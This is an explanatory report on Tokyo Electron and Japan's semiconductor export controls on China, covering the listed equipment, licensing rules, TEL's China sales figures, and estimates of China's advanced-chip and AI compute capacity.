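# Tokyo Electron and Japan's semiconductor export controls on China

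## What does Tokyo Electron make, and what did Japan restrict in 2023?

Tokyo Electron Limited (TEL) is Japan's largest producer of chipmaking equipment, and China has been its largest market. Since 23 July 2023, Japan has required a licence from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) to export 23 types of chipmaking equipment, several of which TEL sells. The United States had restricted sales of similar equipment to China nine months earlier to keep Chinese factories from making advanced chips, including those used to train and run AI models.

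Tokyo Electron (TEL) started in 1963 as a trading house that exported video recorders and car radios. Its annual securities report, *有価証券報告書* (2025), lists sales of ¥2.43 trillion for the year to March 2025, 19,573 employees and more than 96,000 machines shipped over its history, the most in the industry by its own count. Sales were almost unchanged at ¥2.44 trillion (about $15 billion) in fiscal 2026 (April 2025 to March 2026).

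TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* ranks the Dutch firm ASML first, with $27.5 billion in revenue. The rest of the top five are Tokyo Electron (TEL) and three American firms: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Morningstar's *Tokyo Electron Ltd* ranks TEL fourth in wafer-fabrication equipment, with 10% of the overall market in 2025, but TEL has a near-monopoly in one step of the process.

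### One wafer's route through the factory

Chips are made on wafers, thin discs of silicon usually 300 millimetres across. In the factory, or fab, a coater/developer spins a light-sensitive liquid called resist over the wafer and bakes it into an even film. TEL is strongest in these machines, with 91% of the world market in 2025 according to Envalith, a Japanese equity research firm.

The wafer then moves to a scanner, which prints the circuit pattern onto the resist by shining light through a patterned plate called a mask. TEL doesn't make scanners. ASML dominates the scanner market, well ahead of Japan's Nikon and Canon, and is the only company that sells machines using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which prints the finest patterns. The best scanners Chinese fabs have been able to buy use immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, which sends the light through a film of water. After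 exposure, the wafer returns to the coater/developer, which bakes it again and dissolves part of the resist, leaving a stencil.

Etching cuts the stencil's pattern into the material underneath, mostly with plasma (dry etching). TEL had 23% of that market in 2025, also according to Envalith, and competes with Lam Research and Applied Materials. Deposition adds new material, such as insulating films or metal wiring, sometimes one layer of atoms at a time. TEL sells both furnaces that treat many wafers together and machines that treat them singly. The wafer needs cleaning between these steps, and TEL's main Japanese rival in that market is Screen Holdings. The wafer then gets another coat of resist, and the cycle repeats dozens of times for an advanced chip. TEL's last machine in the process is a wafer prober, which tests each chip electrically.

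A fab that lost access to TEL could look to an American company for an etcher, but it would have a much harder time finding another coater/developer.

### The American controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, restricted the sale to China of the most powerful AI chips and of the equipment for making advanced chips at home. For equipment it wrote a short list of deposition machines, under the code 3B090, and added a much wider rule based on where goods end up. Under that rule an exporter needs a licence for any item under American jurisdiction, however ordinary, if the exporter knows that it will help make chips at a Chinese fab producing any of the following:

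- logic chips with non-planar transistors, or of the 16/14-nanometre generation or better;
- DRAM memory with a half-pitch (half the spacing between repeated features) of 18 nanometres or less;
- NAND flash memory with 128 layers or more.

BIS also barred American citizens, residents and companies from supporting production at such fabs without a licence.

American export controls normally cover a machine that TEL builds in Kumamoto or Miyagi only if American parts make up more than a set share of its value. BIS can extend the controls through the Foreign Direct Product Rule and the Entity List. The rule lets it require a licence for goods made abroad with specified American technology or software, or in a plant built with such technology or software. The list names foreign companies and institutions to which suppliers may not send American goods without a licence. BIS added Huawei to the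 list in 2019, and in 2020 it combined the list with the rule to stop foreign factories from making Huawei's chips. In December 2020 it also listed SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker.

In October 2022 BIS applied the Foreign Direct Product Rule to advanced chips and supercomputers, but not to chipmaking machines from allied countries, so Washington needed those countries' help. If Applied Materials and Lam Research stopped selling and TEL did not, Chinese fabs could buy many of the same kinds of machine in Japan, and the American firms would lose revenue for little gain in security. Bangkok Post's *Japan tightens exports of chip gear* (2023) described TEL and ASML as the two other suppliers whose cooperation the United States needed. The BBC's *US-China chip war* recounts that Washington asked Japan and the Netherlands for similar restrictions, and that the Dutch announced theirs in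 March 2023. When BIS extended the rule to equipment in December 2024, it exempted exports from Japan and the Netherlands, which by then had their own controls.

### Japan's 23 items

METI imposed the 2023 restrictions by adding items to an existing control list, which required no new law. According to Hogan Lovells' *Japan’s New Chip Equipment Export Rules Take Effect*, the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act already required exporters to obtain METI's approval for listed goods (Article 48) and listed technology (Article 25). Nishimura Yasutoshi, the minister at the time, announced the draft amendment on 31 March 2023. METI published the final text, *輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令* (2023), on 23 May, and it took effect two months later.

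CISTEC, a Tokyo body that advises exporters on security controls, sorted the items by process step in its *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023). METI does not name suppliers, so the last column below is based on a comparison with TEL's product lines.

| Process step | Items | Examples | Does TEL sell this kind of machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposition | 11 | Machines that lay down cobalt, tungsten or ruthenium; machines that grow silicon-germanium crystal | Yes |
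| Lithography | 4 | Immersion scanners; coater/developers for EUV; protective covers for EUV masks | Only the coater/developers |
| Etching | 3 | Plasma etchers with fine gas and temperature control; wet etchers for silicon-germanium | Yes |
| Cleaning | 3 | Vacuum removal of residue; wet cleaners that treat the surface before drying | Yes |
| Annealing | 1 | Vacuum heat treatment that closes gaps in metal wiring | It sells related heat-treatment machines |
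| Inspection | 1 | Defect checks on EUV masks | No |

The scanner threshold shows how precisely METI aimed. The ordinance covers machines with a light source of 193 nanometres or longer for which

0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture ≤ 45.

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers. In air it cannot exceed 1, so a "dry" 193-nanometre scanner cannot score below about 48 and stays off the list. Water raises that limit, and a typical immersion scanner has an aperture of 1.35. It scores about 36, which puts it on the list. The older international threshold used a multiplier of 0.35 in the same formula, which gave that machine a score of 50 and left it uncontrolled.

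The etching thresholds matter more for TEL. A plasma etcher that cuts straight down needed a licence in 2023 if it combined a pulsed radio-frequency power supply, a gas valve that switches in under 300 milliseconds, and a chuck (the plate that holds the wafer) with at least 20 separately heated or cooled zones. Each feature helps the machine cut cleanly and evenly across the wafer. Another entry covers etchers that remove silicon-germanium at least 100 times faster than silicon. Chipmakers use that selectivity to build the newest transistors. They stack alternating layers of the two materials and etch away the silicon-germanium, leaving thin sheets of silicon.

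TEL has a near-monopoly on coater/developers, but the ordinance covers only those designed for EUV resist. Chinese fabs had little use for those machines because they have not been able to buy EUV scanners. The 2023 list omitted the coater/developers used with immersion scanners, so Japan left its strongest leverage over Chinese fabs largely unused.

### Who needs which licence

Exports of the 23 items need a licence whatever the destination, but the licence is easier to get for some destinations than others. For 42 countries and territories, exporters can use a general form of bulk licence, which covers many shipments at once. According to CISTEC, these are the 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, minus Russia and Japan, plus Taiwan and Singapore. Governments use the arrangement to coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods.

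China is among the roughly 160 other countries. Nishimura confirmed in METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023) that general licences would not be available for them, and news reports concluded that every sale to China would need an individual licence. METI's notice on licence types, *「輸出貿易管理令の運用について」等の一部改正について* (2023), is slightly more lenient. It permits a "specific bulk licence" for one group of destinations, and Hogan Lovells place China in that group. This licence covers repeated deals with one customer in a continuing business relationship. That could matter to TEL, which sells to the same fabs year after year, though an exporter must first show METI that its internal compliance is sound.

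An applicant for an individual licence has to identify the end user and submit contracts or purchase orders, and METI can also ask for plant layouts and a certificate of end use. Nishimura described a single test, whether there is a risk of military use. Where METI finds none, he said, "exports will be permitted as usual." Under the test he described, a Chinese fab making advanced chips for civilian customers could still get Japanese machines. BIS, by contrast, adopted a presumption in 2022 that it would refuse licences for advanced fabs under Chinese ownership.

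According to Hogan Lovells, penalties for violating the controls include up to ten years in prison, company fines of up to ¥1 billion or five times the value of the goods (whichever is higher), and an export ban of up to three years.

### What Tokyo said and how Beijing answered

Nishimura told reporters that the restrictions were meant to stop advanced chips from reaching military users and to meet Japan's responsibilities as a country that owns the technology. He said Japan was not aiming them at any particular country or trying to align with Washington.

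Not everyone in Japan was convinced. Jiji Press put the words "with exports to China in mind" in the headline of *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023) and wrote that Japan had fallen into step with the United States. CISTEC welcomed the measure as a first step in cooperation among like-minded countries, but in its formal comment, *貨物等省令一部改正による半導体製造装置の２３管理品目追加に関する意見* (2023), it admitted to being somewhat puzzled that the ministry had not presented the measure that way to the press. The legal text supports Nishimura on one point, because it names no country. But the timing and the prior talks with Washington make it hard to believe that China was incidental.

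Beijing saw the restrictions as aimed at China. Chinese officials had already argued that such restrictions threatened the stability of global supply chains and that the national-security case for them was dubious, according to the Bangkok Post. When METI published the ordinance in May, China's commerce ministry called it an abuse of export controls and a serious departure from free trade, and warned that it would hurt companies in both countries. Hideki Yasuda, an analyst at Toyo Securities, told the Bangkok Post that over the long term the controls would force China to develop its own machines.

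### How the Japanese and American rules differ

Japan's list covered more deposition equipment than the US list did. CISTEC estimated that one Japanese deposition entry covered at least 95% of what BIS had listed under 3B090, and the other ten deposition entries had no counterpart there. Nishimura was therefore right that the lists differed in content.

The larger difference is that Japan had only a list. CISTEC counted this as an advantage, because an exporter can check a machine against written specifications without investigating what the customer makes. But a Japanese etcher just short of METI's thresholds needed no licence under the 2023 list even if it was going to China's most advanced fab, while an American etcher with the same specifications and destination needed one.

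Japan's ordinance also covers parts and accessories for the listed machines, software for using them, and technology for designing or building them. It does not restrict a valve for an unlisted machine. BIS controls parts by destination, so an American supplier needs a licence to ship the same valve to an advanced Chinese fab, and in many cases to a Chinese equipment maker that wants to build it into its own machines.

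American law also applies to goods and people abroad in ways that Japanese law does not. According to Hogan Lovells, the new rules do not cover the re-export of machines that left Japan under a METI licence, although METI can ask the exporter to report it. Japan also does not restrict its citizens who live abroad and work in another country's chip industry. The United States does restrict American engineers in China, and this difference has since contributed to a dispute over who may service machines that Chinese fabs already own.

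### Additions since 2023

METI has lengthened the list twice. The first amendment, described in METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る省令等改正* (2024), took effect on 8 September 2024. It added quantum computers, certain scanning electron microscopes for imaging chips, and the technology for designing and making gate-all-around transistors, the newest kind. It also revised the thresholds for seven of the original 23 items, including immersion scanners and several deposition and cleaning machines. METI's stated reason was a level playing field with other countries' controls.

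The second amendment was much bigger and affects TEL more directly. METI published it in March and April 2025, and it took effect on 28 May. METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正（重要・新興品目等）* (2025) shows the etcher thresholds loosening in the direction that catches more machines: the valve may now take up to 500 milliseconds to switch, and ten temperature zones are enough. New entries cover:

- etchers for through-silicon vias, the vertical connections that join stacked chips such as the high-bandwidth memory beside AI processors;
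- further deposition machines, including some for molybdenum and ruthenium;
- single-wafer cleaners that use supercritical carbon dioxide, which dries delicate structures without collapsing them;
- machines that reshape patterns after EUV exposure;
- equipment that upgrades an immersion scanner to align successive layers within 2.4 nanometres while raising its output by at least 1%.

The same amendment put AI chips on Japan's list. METI scores a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of those operations. Exporters need a licence for a chip that scores 6,000 or more and can exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or faster. In METI's worked example, two processing units that each perform 200 trillion 16-bit operations per second together score 6,400.

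By this stage Japan was following American drafting closely. METI's new entry for wafer inspection covers machines that handle wafers of 300 millimetres or more, detect defects of 21 nanometres or smaller, and have either a light source below 400 nanometres or one of three kinds of electron-beam equipment. CISTEC (2026) prints the American entry 3B993.q beside it for reference and cautions that the two may not match exactly, but the numbers are identical. BIS had created the 3B993 category in December 2024, less than four months before METI published its amendment.

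Japan has been more cautious about naming companies. Its nearest equivalent to the Entity List is METI's End User List, part of the "catch-all" controls on goods that no list covers. The End User List names foreign organisations that METI suspects of links to weapons programmes, historically weapons of mass destruction and missiles. An exporter dealing with one of them must apply for a licence unless the goods clearly have no such use. METI added Chinese organisations to the list in January 2025 and again that September.

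## What happened to Tokyo Electron's sales in China?

TEL's sales in China rose by more than half in the fiscal year when Japan's licence rule took effect, and by another quarter the year after. They have since fallen, in yen and as a share of its total sales, but remain well above their level before the controls.

TEL classifies each sale by the customer's location, so its China sales can include sales to foreign-owned fabs there. The figures cover parts and servicing as well as new machines.

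| Period | TEL's total sales (¥ billion) | China's share | Sales in China (¥ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 (April 2022–March 2023) | 2,209.0 | 24% | 527 |
| Fiscal 2024 | 1,830.5 | 44.4% | 813.3 |
| Fiscal 2025 | 2,431.6 | 41.7% | 1,015.1 |
| April–June 2023 | 391.7 | 39.3% | 154 |
| April–June 2024 | 555 | about 50% | about 277 |
| July–September 2024 | 566.5 | 41.3% | 234 |
| October–December 2024 | 654.5 | 42.7% | 279 |
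| January–March 2025 | 655.4 | 34.3% | 225 |
| April–June 2025 | 549.6 | 38.6% | 212.1 |
| July–September 2025 | 630.0 | – | – |
| October–December 2025 | 552.1 | 31.8% | 175.5 |
| January–March 2026 | 711.8 | about 27% | about 192 |

The figures for sales in China in fiscal 2024 and 2025 come from TEL's annual securities report, and the ¥527 billion for fiscal 2023 comes from Statista's *Sales of Tokyo Electron Ltd. in fiscal year 2023, by region* (2023). Most of the quarterly amounts are China's share of sales multiplied by total sales. The four quarters of fiscal 2025 add up to about ¥1,015 billion, which matches the annual report.

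Quartr's *Tokyo Electron (8035) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2025) mentions strong Chinese demand in the half-year to September 2025 but gives no share for July–September. The table ends in March 2026 because DoNews' report on the April–June results, *东京电子2027财年Q1营收增33.3%，AI驱动业绩超预期* (2026), and Reuters' report on the October forecast, *Tokyo Electron sees robust profit growth amid jitters over AI returns* (2026), give no figure for China.

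### Why sales rose after the controls began

Japan's 23-item rule took effect three weeks into the July–September 2023 quarter. China's share had already reached 39.3% in the previous quarter, according to a CNBC story carried by NBC DFW. Much of that early jump came from weaker sales elsewhere. DIGITIMES reported that TEL's total sales that quarter were 17% lower than a year earlier, as chipmakers cut investment in a poor market for consumer electronics.

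In fiscal 2024, Tokyo Electron's sales in China grew by ¥286 billion, while its sales everywhere else fell by 40%, from ¥1,682 billion to ¥1,017 billion. China's share of total sales rose to 44%. If sales elsewhere had held steady, it would have risen to about 33%.

Still, ¥286 billion is a large increase in equipment sales to a country under new export controls. In October–December 2023, the first full quarter under the Japanese rule, TEL's total sales rose 8.4% from the previous quarter. On its earnings call for that quarter, TEL attributed most of the increase to China.

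Chinese customers were mainly buying machines for mature chips, the older generations used in cars, appliances and industrial equipment. Japan's list targeted machines for advanced chips and left most of this trade unrestricted. In its *TOELY Q4 2024 Earnings Call*, Tokyo Electron said China made up more than 40% of its fiscal 2024 sales because of investment in mature chips. The annual securities report links that investment to China's drive to make more of its own chips. Fortune (2023) reported in December 2023 that there was plenty of money to be made in China on low-end equipment.

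In Tokyo Electron's *TOELY Q4 2025 Earnings Call* on 1 May 2025, chief executive Toshiki Kawai estimated that China had accounted for about 45% of world spending on wafer-fab equipment in 2024, and that 70% of China's spending was for ordinary logic chips. On those figures, ordinary logic production in China accounted for nearly a third of world spending on this equipment.

Chinese chipmakers also sped up their purchases because they expected stricter American restrictions, according to Arpu's *Tokyo Electron Shifts Focus to AI as China Slowdown Looms*, which cites the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. Kawai told investors that early investment by Chinese customers, along with AI, had helped TEL reach record sales and profit in fiscal 2025.

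Hiroshi Kawamoto, TEL's head of finance, said that some shipments had moved from January–March 2025 to October–December 2024. TEL records most of a machine's price on delivery, so an early delivery raises sales in one quarter and lowers them in the next. Sales in China fell from ¥279 billion to ¥225 billion between those quarters, although TEL's total barely changed. BIS extended the American rules on foreign-made equipment in December 2024. Kawamoto didn't name those rules as the reason, and Japan was exempt from them, but Chinese buyers could not be sure the exemption would last.

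The controls probably increased Tokyo Electron's business in China for about two years. They left the largest part of the market open and gave customers a reason to buy sooner.

### A smaller share can still mean more sales

News reports usually quote China's share of TEL's sales, which can be misleading. In January–March 2026, that share fell to about 27%, from 31.8% in the previous quarter, but TEL's total sales grew by 29%, to ¥711.8 billion. Its sales in China therefore rose by roughly 10%, from ¥175.5 billion to about ¥192 billion (27% of the total).

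The 27% figure is less certain than the other shares in the table, but with total sales of ¥711.8 billion, any share above 24.7% means that Chinese sales grew.

Over fiscal 2026 as a whole, however, sales in China clearly fell in yen too. The three quarters with known shares add up to about ¥580 billion. To reach the previous year's ¥1,015 billion, China would have had to account for 69% of TEL's sales in the remaining quarter, July–September 2025, far more than in any other quarter. Kawamoto had told Nikkei, as Arpu reports, that China's share would fall to "the 30% range" in fiscal 2026 and that the amount in yen could fall as well.

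### Early buying ends

In May 2025, TEL itself gave two reasons: shipments had moved into the previous quarter, and investment by what it called emerging customers, meaning China's newer chipmakers, had peaked. Koichi Yatsuda, of the investor relations department, said that these newer firms had cut spending drastically while established Chinese customers kept investing. Kawamoto added that Chinese investment in DRAM was also down.

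Other Japanese suppliers described a similar cycle. Toshio Hiroe, the president of Screen Holdings, said in late 2024 that Chinese customers were starting up the machines they had bought and would invest less for a while, according to TrendForce (2024), a Taiwanese market-research firm. Kokusai Electric, which makes deposition equipment, had lower sales in April–June 2025 because shipments to China returned to normal after a burst of deliveries, according to Quartr's *Kokusai Electric (6525) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2025). Since all three companies saw the same pattern, TEL's own products were probably not the only cause of its problem.

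But total sales of chipmaking equipment in China barely changed, at $49.3 billion in 2025 against $49.6 billion in 2024, according to SEAJ (2026), the Japanese association of equipment makers. Those figures are in dollars, follow calendar years and include testing and packaging machines, so they aren't exactly comparable with TEL's accounts. Even so, a large fall in sales at one of the main suppliers in a flat market suggests that customers were buying different kinds of machines or buying from someone else.

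### How much did the controls take away?

In May 2025, an analyst asked Kawai how regulation was changing the Chinese market, and he answered that he did not see any significant change. By December, TrendForce's *Tokyo Electron Sees AI-Driven Sales Hitting 40% by FY2026, Offsetting China Slowdown* (2025) was describing American export controls as a blow to toolmakers around the world and TEL as scrambling to replace Chinese orders.

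Japan's longer control list, which covers more of TEL's etchers, took effect on 28 May 2025. China's share of TEL's sales fell from 38.6% in that quarter to 31.8% in October–December. The timing is consistent with the controls reducing sales, but early buying was ending in the same months, and the two effects can't be separated using the sales figures. TEL's accounts also don't include orders that customers never placed because they expected METI to refuse a licence. Without any controls, sales might have been higher throughout, including in the boom years.

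Tokyo Electron probably lost fewer sales in China directly to the export controls than to the end of early buying, since most of the boom there was in mature equipment that needed no licence. But the expectation of new rules caused much of that early buying, and therefore part of the later slump. It also gave Chinese fabs a strong reason to find domestic suppliers.

### Chinese toolmakers catch up

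Kawai was franker about competition than about regulation, saying in the same call that Chinese toolmakers were growing rapidly and gaining share in China, especially in equipment for commodity chips, where it is harder for a company like TEL to stand out. Most of TEL's extra sales in China had come from this type of equipment.

The research firm MIR estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of front-end equipment, the machines that form circuits on the wafer, rose from 10% in 2021 to 21% in 2025. Beijing has reportedly been speeding up this shift. TrendForce's *Top Five Japanese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly See 10% China Sales Drop* (2026), citing the Japanese news site Newswitch, says that chipmakers in China must now buy more than 50% of their equipment from domestic suppliers when they build new production lines. The target for mature chips should rise to around 70% by 2027.

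The companies that stand to gain include Naura, backed by Beijing's city government, and Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC), backed by Shanghai's. Naura is mass-producing etchers for 28-nanometre chips, and AMEC has begun testing 14-nanometre tools at SMIC. Huawei has sent engineers to Naura and to another toolmaker, SiCarrier, to help with development.

A 50% quota would hurt some of TEL's products more than others. A fab could meet it by buying Chinese etchers and deposition machines and still order its coater/developers from TEL, which has few rivals in that step. TEL's etching, deposition and cleaning businesses look much more exposed.

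Nikkei's June 2026 count of five Japanese companies suggests that the damage is concentrated in front-end equipment. TEL, Screen Holdings, Kokusai Electric, Advantest and Disco together sold ¥1.47 trillion of equipment in China in the year to March 2026, the first decline in the combined figure. TrendForce's account of the count gives the fall as 10% in one place and 12% in another, most likely because Japanese newspapers often round changes to tenths, so that 12% becomes "about one-tenth". If the fall was 12%, the total was about ¥1.67 trillion the year before, and TEL supplied roughly three-fifths of it.

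The combined sales in China of the three front-end companies (TEL, Screen and Kokusai) fell by nearly 20%. If TEL's sales there fell by about as much, they came to a little over ¥810 billion in fiscal 2026, or a third of its total sales. China's share in the July–September quarter, which is missing from the table, would then be about 37%, a plausible figure because it lies between the shares for the quarters before and after.

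Meanwhile Advantest, which makes chip testers, grew by roughly 20%, and Disco, whose machines grind and cut finished wafers, by nearly 10%. The split between these gains and the front-end losses does not prove that Chinese competitors or export controls caused the losses, even though both are concentrated in front-end equipment. The end of early buying would produce the same split, because a fab that has stopped buying etchers and started running the ones it has will need more testing and cutting equipment.

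China's share of ASML's sales fell by eight percentage points to 19% in the first quarter of 2026, which TrendForce also cites as a sign that Chinese firms are taking business from foreign rivals. This is weak evidence, since China's best-known scanner maker, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, is still testing its 28-nanometre immersion machine, and China's share could have fallen because other customers bought more.

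Sales that TEL lost because customers had stocked up should return when those customers expand again, but sales lost to Naura probably won't. The rise in January–March 2026 is too short to show how much of the lost business will return. In May 2025, TEL expected Chinese spending to stay roughly flat through 2026 and growth to come from elsewhere.

### AI demand replaces the lost sales

TEL's sales outside China had already begun to grow while China was booming. In fiscal 2025 its sales in Taiwan doubled to ¥411 billion and its sales in South Korea rose 44% to ¥409 billion, according to its annual securities report. Sales to DRAM makers rose 59%, largely because AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which takes more etching and bonding than ordinary DRAM. Industry-wide equipment sales in Taiwan rose 90% in 2025, according to SEAJ.

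At first this only kept total sales roughly flat. TEL cut its profit forecast for fiscal 2026, blaming slower sales in China and changes in customers' investment plans (Chiang and Hsiao, *Tokyo Electron revises profit outlook amid China sales slowdown and market shifts*). Sales for the year rose 0.5%, but operating profit fell 10.4% to ¥624.9 billion (Quartr, *Tokyo Electron (8035) Q4 2026 earnings summary*, 2026). Net profit rose 5.6% to ¥574.4 billion only because TEL made ¥115.4 billion by selling shareholdings.

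Sales then rose to ¥732.4 billion in April–June 2026, a third more than a year earlier. DoNews attributes about 30% of equipment revenue to AI. *Tokyo Electron raises outlook as AI data center spending lifts memory demand* (Chiang, 2026) reports that TEL raised its half-year profit outlook in July, citing investment in AI data centres. On 30 October, TEL forecast an operating profit of ¥1.17 trillion for the year to March 2027, up 87%. That increase of about ¥545 billion is larger than TEL's total sales in China in the last fiscal year before the controls.

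TEL now depends less on Chinese fabs and more on AI spending. Reuters reported that TEL's shares closed down 5% before it announced the forecast that day, as investors worried about whether that spending would pay off. Kawamoto told reporters that he saw no sign of a slowdown.

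## Have the controls limited China's advanced chips and AI computing capacity?

Chinese fabs bought huge amounts of foreign equipment during the boom, but China still produces little AI compute, the total capacity of chips available to train and run AI models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The equipment controls are one cause of this gap, along with American bans on selling Huawei memory and foundry services and the fast growth of Nvidia's own output.

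### From machines to working chips

A fab's machines set how many wafers it can process in a month. Each wafer holds a certain number of chips, and only some of them work. That share is the yield, so

working chips = wafers × chips per wafer × yield.

A hypothetical example with invented numbers shows how weaker equipment can reduce computing capacity. Fab A has the best equipment. It processes 10,000 wafers a month with 80 chips on each, and 80% of the chips work, so it makes 640,000 working chips. Fab B has weaker scanners, so its wafers, which also hold 80 chips each, need extra passes through the machines. It finishes only 6,000 wafers a month, and the extra steps cut its yield to 40%. It therefore makes 192,000 working chips, or 30% of Fab A's output. If its coarser process also makes each chip half as fast, Fab B supplies 15% as much computing power.

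AI chips also need memory. If Fab B's customer can find memory for only 50,000 chips, the other 142,000 are useless until more arrives.

Yield, the share of chips that work, falls steeply as chips get larger, because a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. If defects are scattered at random, yield is roughly e^(−defect density × area). Epoch AI illustrates this with Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone chip, which measures 137 square millimetres. If 70% of those chips work, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre chips with the same defect density would. The 70% is an assumption, but the example shows why Huawei has shrunk the dies (single pieces of silicon) in its AI chips. The Ascend 910C, its best AI chip of 2025, joined two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the Ascend 950 of 2026 joins two of about 400. On the same assumption, yield per die would rise from 18% to 35%.

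### Multi-patterning

The finest lines an immersion scanner can print in one exposure repeat about every 80 nanometres, but some lines in SMIC's newest process, N+3, repeat every 32. SMIC makes these finer lines with multi-patterning, which means repeating exposure, deposition and etching. The extra passes are a burden for the company.

The simplest version splits a dense pattern between two masks. The fab coats, exposes, develops and etches the wafer for the first mask, then repeats these steps for the second. The second set of lines has to fall exactly between the first set, and a misalignment of a few nanometres can ruin the chip.

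A "self-aligned" version avoids some of that risk, at the price of more deposition and etching:

1. The scanner prints widely spaced lines, and an etcher cuts them into a temporary layer.
2. A deposition machine coats the lines, sides included, with a thin film.
3. An etcher removes the film everywhere except on the sides.
4. Another etch removes the original lines. Two thin walls now stand where each line was, at half the spacing.

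Repeating steps 2 to 4 halves the spacing again. The fab usually needs further masks to cut the finished lines to length.

Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut open a Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone chip made on SMIC's N+3 process, and examined its layers with electron microscopes for *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* The spacing of the ridges that form its transistors is consistent with a pattern printed at 128 nanometres and halved twice, to 32. The lowest layer of wiring also needed two halvings, while the wiring they found on N6, a comparable process at the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, needs only one. N+3 is slightly denser than N6, with 113 million transistors per square millimetre against 108 million, but it needs more masks and has less room for error.

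Each additional exposure sends the wafer through a coater/developer again, and each halving of the pitch adds deposition, etching and cleaning. TEL sells machines for all of these steps. The Dutch government has kept EUV scanners out of China, so a Chinese fab needs more of these machines for each advanced wafer. A fab that cannot get enough etchers will process fewer wafers, even if it has plenty of scanners.

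### How many advanced wafers can SMIC process?

Estimates of China's advanced chip production differ by more than a factor of two. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) that SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, a figure it called conservative, then 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. But in February 2026 unnamed sources told Nikkei that the whole country was producing fewer than 20,000 wafers of 7- and 5-nanometre-class chips, presumably a month, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026).

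Part of the gap may come from comparing capacity with output, since a fab can own machines it has not yet brought into full production. Still, Nikkei's figure is more recent and covers more companies, so SemiAnalysis may have expected too fast a build-up. Nikkei's sources also said China wants to reach 100,000 wafers within one or two years. Hua Hong, the second-largest Chinese foundry, will add only several thousand a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

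Even the low figure is probably enough for Huawei's AI chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026, which need 2.14 million dies. About 140 dies of that size fit on a wafer. At a yield of 35%, Huawei would need around 4,000 wafers a month, or around 8,000 at half that yield.

But other customers want the same wafers. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's limited output as a more immediate constraint on China's attempt to replace Nvidia than chip design ability. SMIC also has to make Huawei's phone processors. Huawei, the favoured customer, could still get what it needs even if the industry as a whole faces a shortage.

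### Huawei is short of memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked DRAM beside an AI processor, supplies it with data much faster than ordinary memory can. Epoch AI considers HBM the main limit on Huawei's production. Its 2026 estimate adds up the chips that each source of memory could support:

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Lower-bandwidth DRAM, possibly from the Chinese firm CXMT | 750,000 |
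| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM left over from 2025, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The total of 1.5 million is a median, and it matches what the Wall Street Journal reported about Huawei's own plans. Nvidia will probably make 5.9 million chips in the same year. Epoch AI converts each chip's peak speed into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Huawei's output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei's median share is about 4%, and it reaches 6% at the extremes of the uncertainty ranges. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes about 80% of China's domestic AI compute, so adding its Chinese rivals would raise the median share only to about 5%.

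The comparison uses theoretical speeds. Huawei's chips probably perform worse in practice because its software is less mature, although Huawei partly compensates by linking hundreds or thousands of chips into one system.

Chips with foreign memory make up a larger share of Huawei's AI compute than of its unit count. A 950 is worth about half an H100, so the 1.07 million 950s supply roughly 540,000 of the 880,000 H100 equivalents. The 910Cs supply the remaining 340,000. Including the 950DTs with smuggled memory, more than two-fifths of Huawei's AI compute in 2026 depends on foreign HBM that it stockpiled before the American ban of December 2024 or has obtained illegally since. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Its smuggling figures are much less reliable than its other estimates because it infers them from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue.

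Estimates for 2025 varied even more. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, collects several. The US government estimated that at most 200,000 Ascend chips were made in China. Another estimate was 800,000, which included chips that relied on stockpiled parts. The same analysis included a forecast that the total would drop to around 300,000 in 2026 if HBM remained scarce. Epoch AI also estimates 800,000 for 2025. The predicted drop didn't happen, mainly because Huawei designed the 950PR to work without HBM. But only 320,000 of the chips in the table use newly made or newly smuggled HBM, so the forecast was close to right about how many chips the HBM supply would support.

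China is just beginning to produce HBM. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that CXMT was starting 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 and will be starting 30,000 a month at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes five months between starting a wafer and finishing an AI chip, so little of the 2026 increase would reach customers that year.

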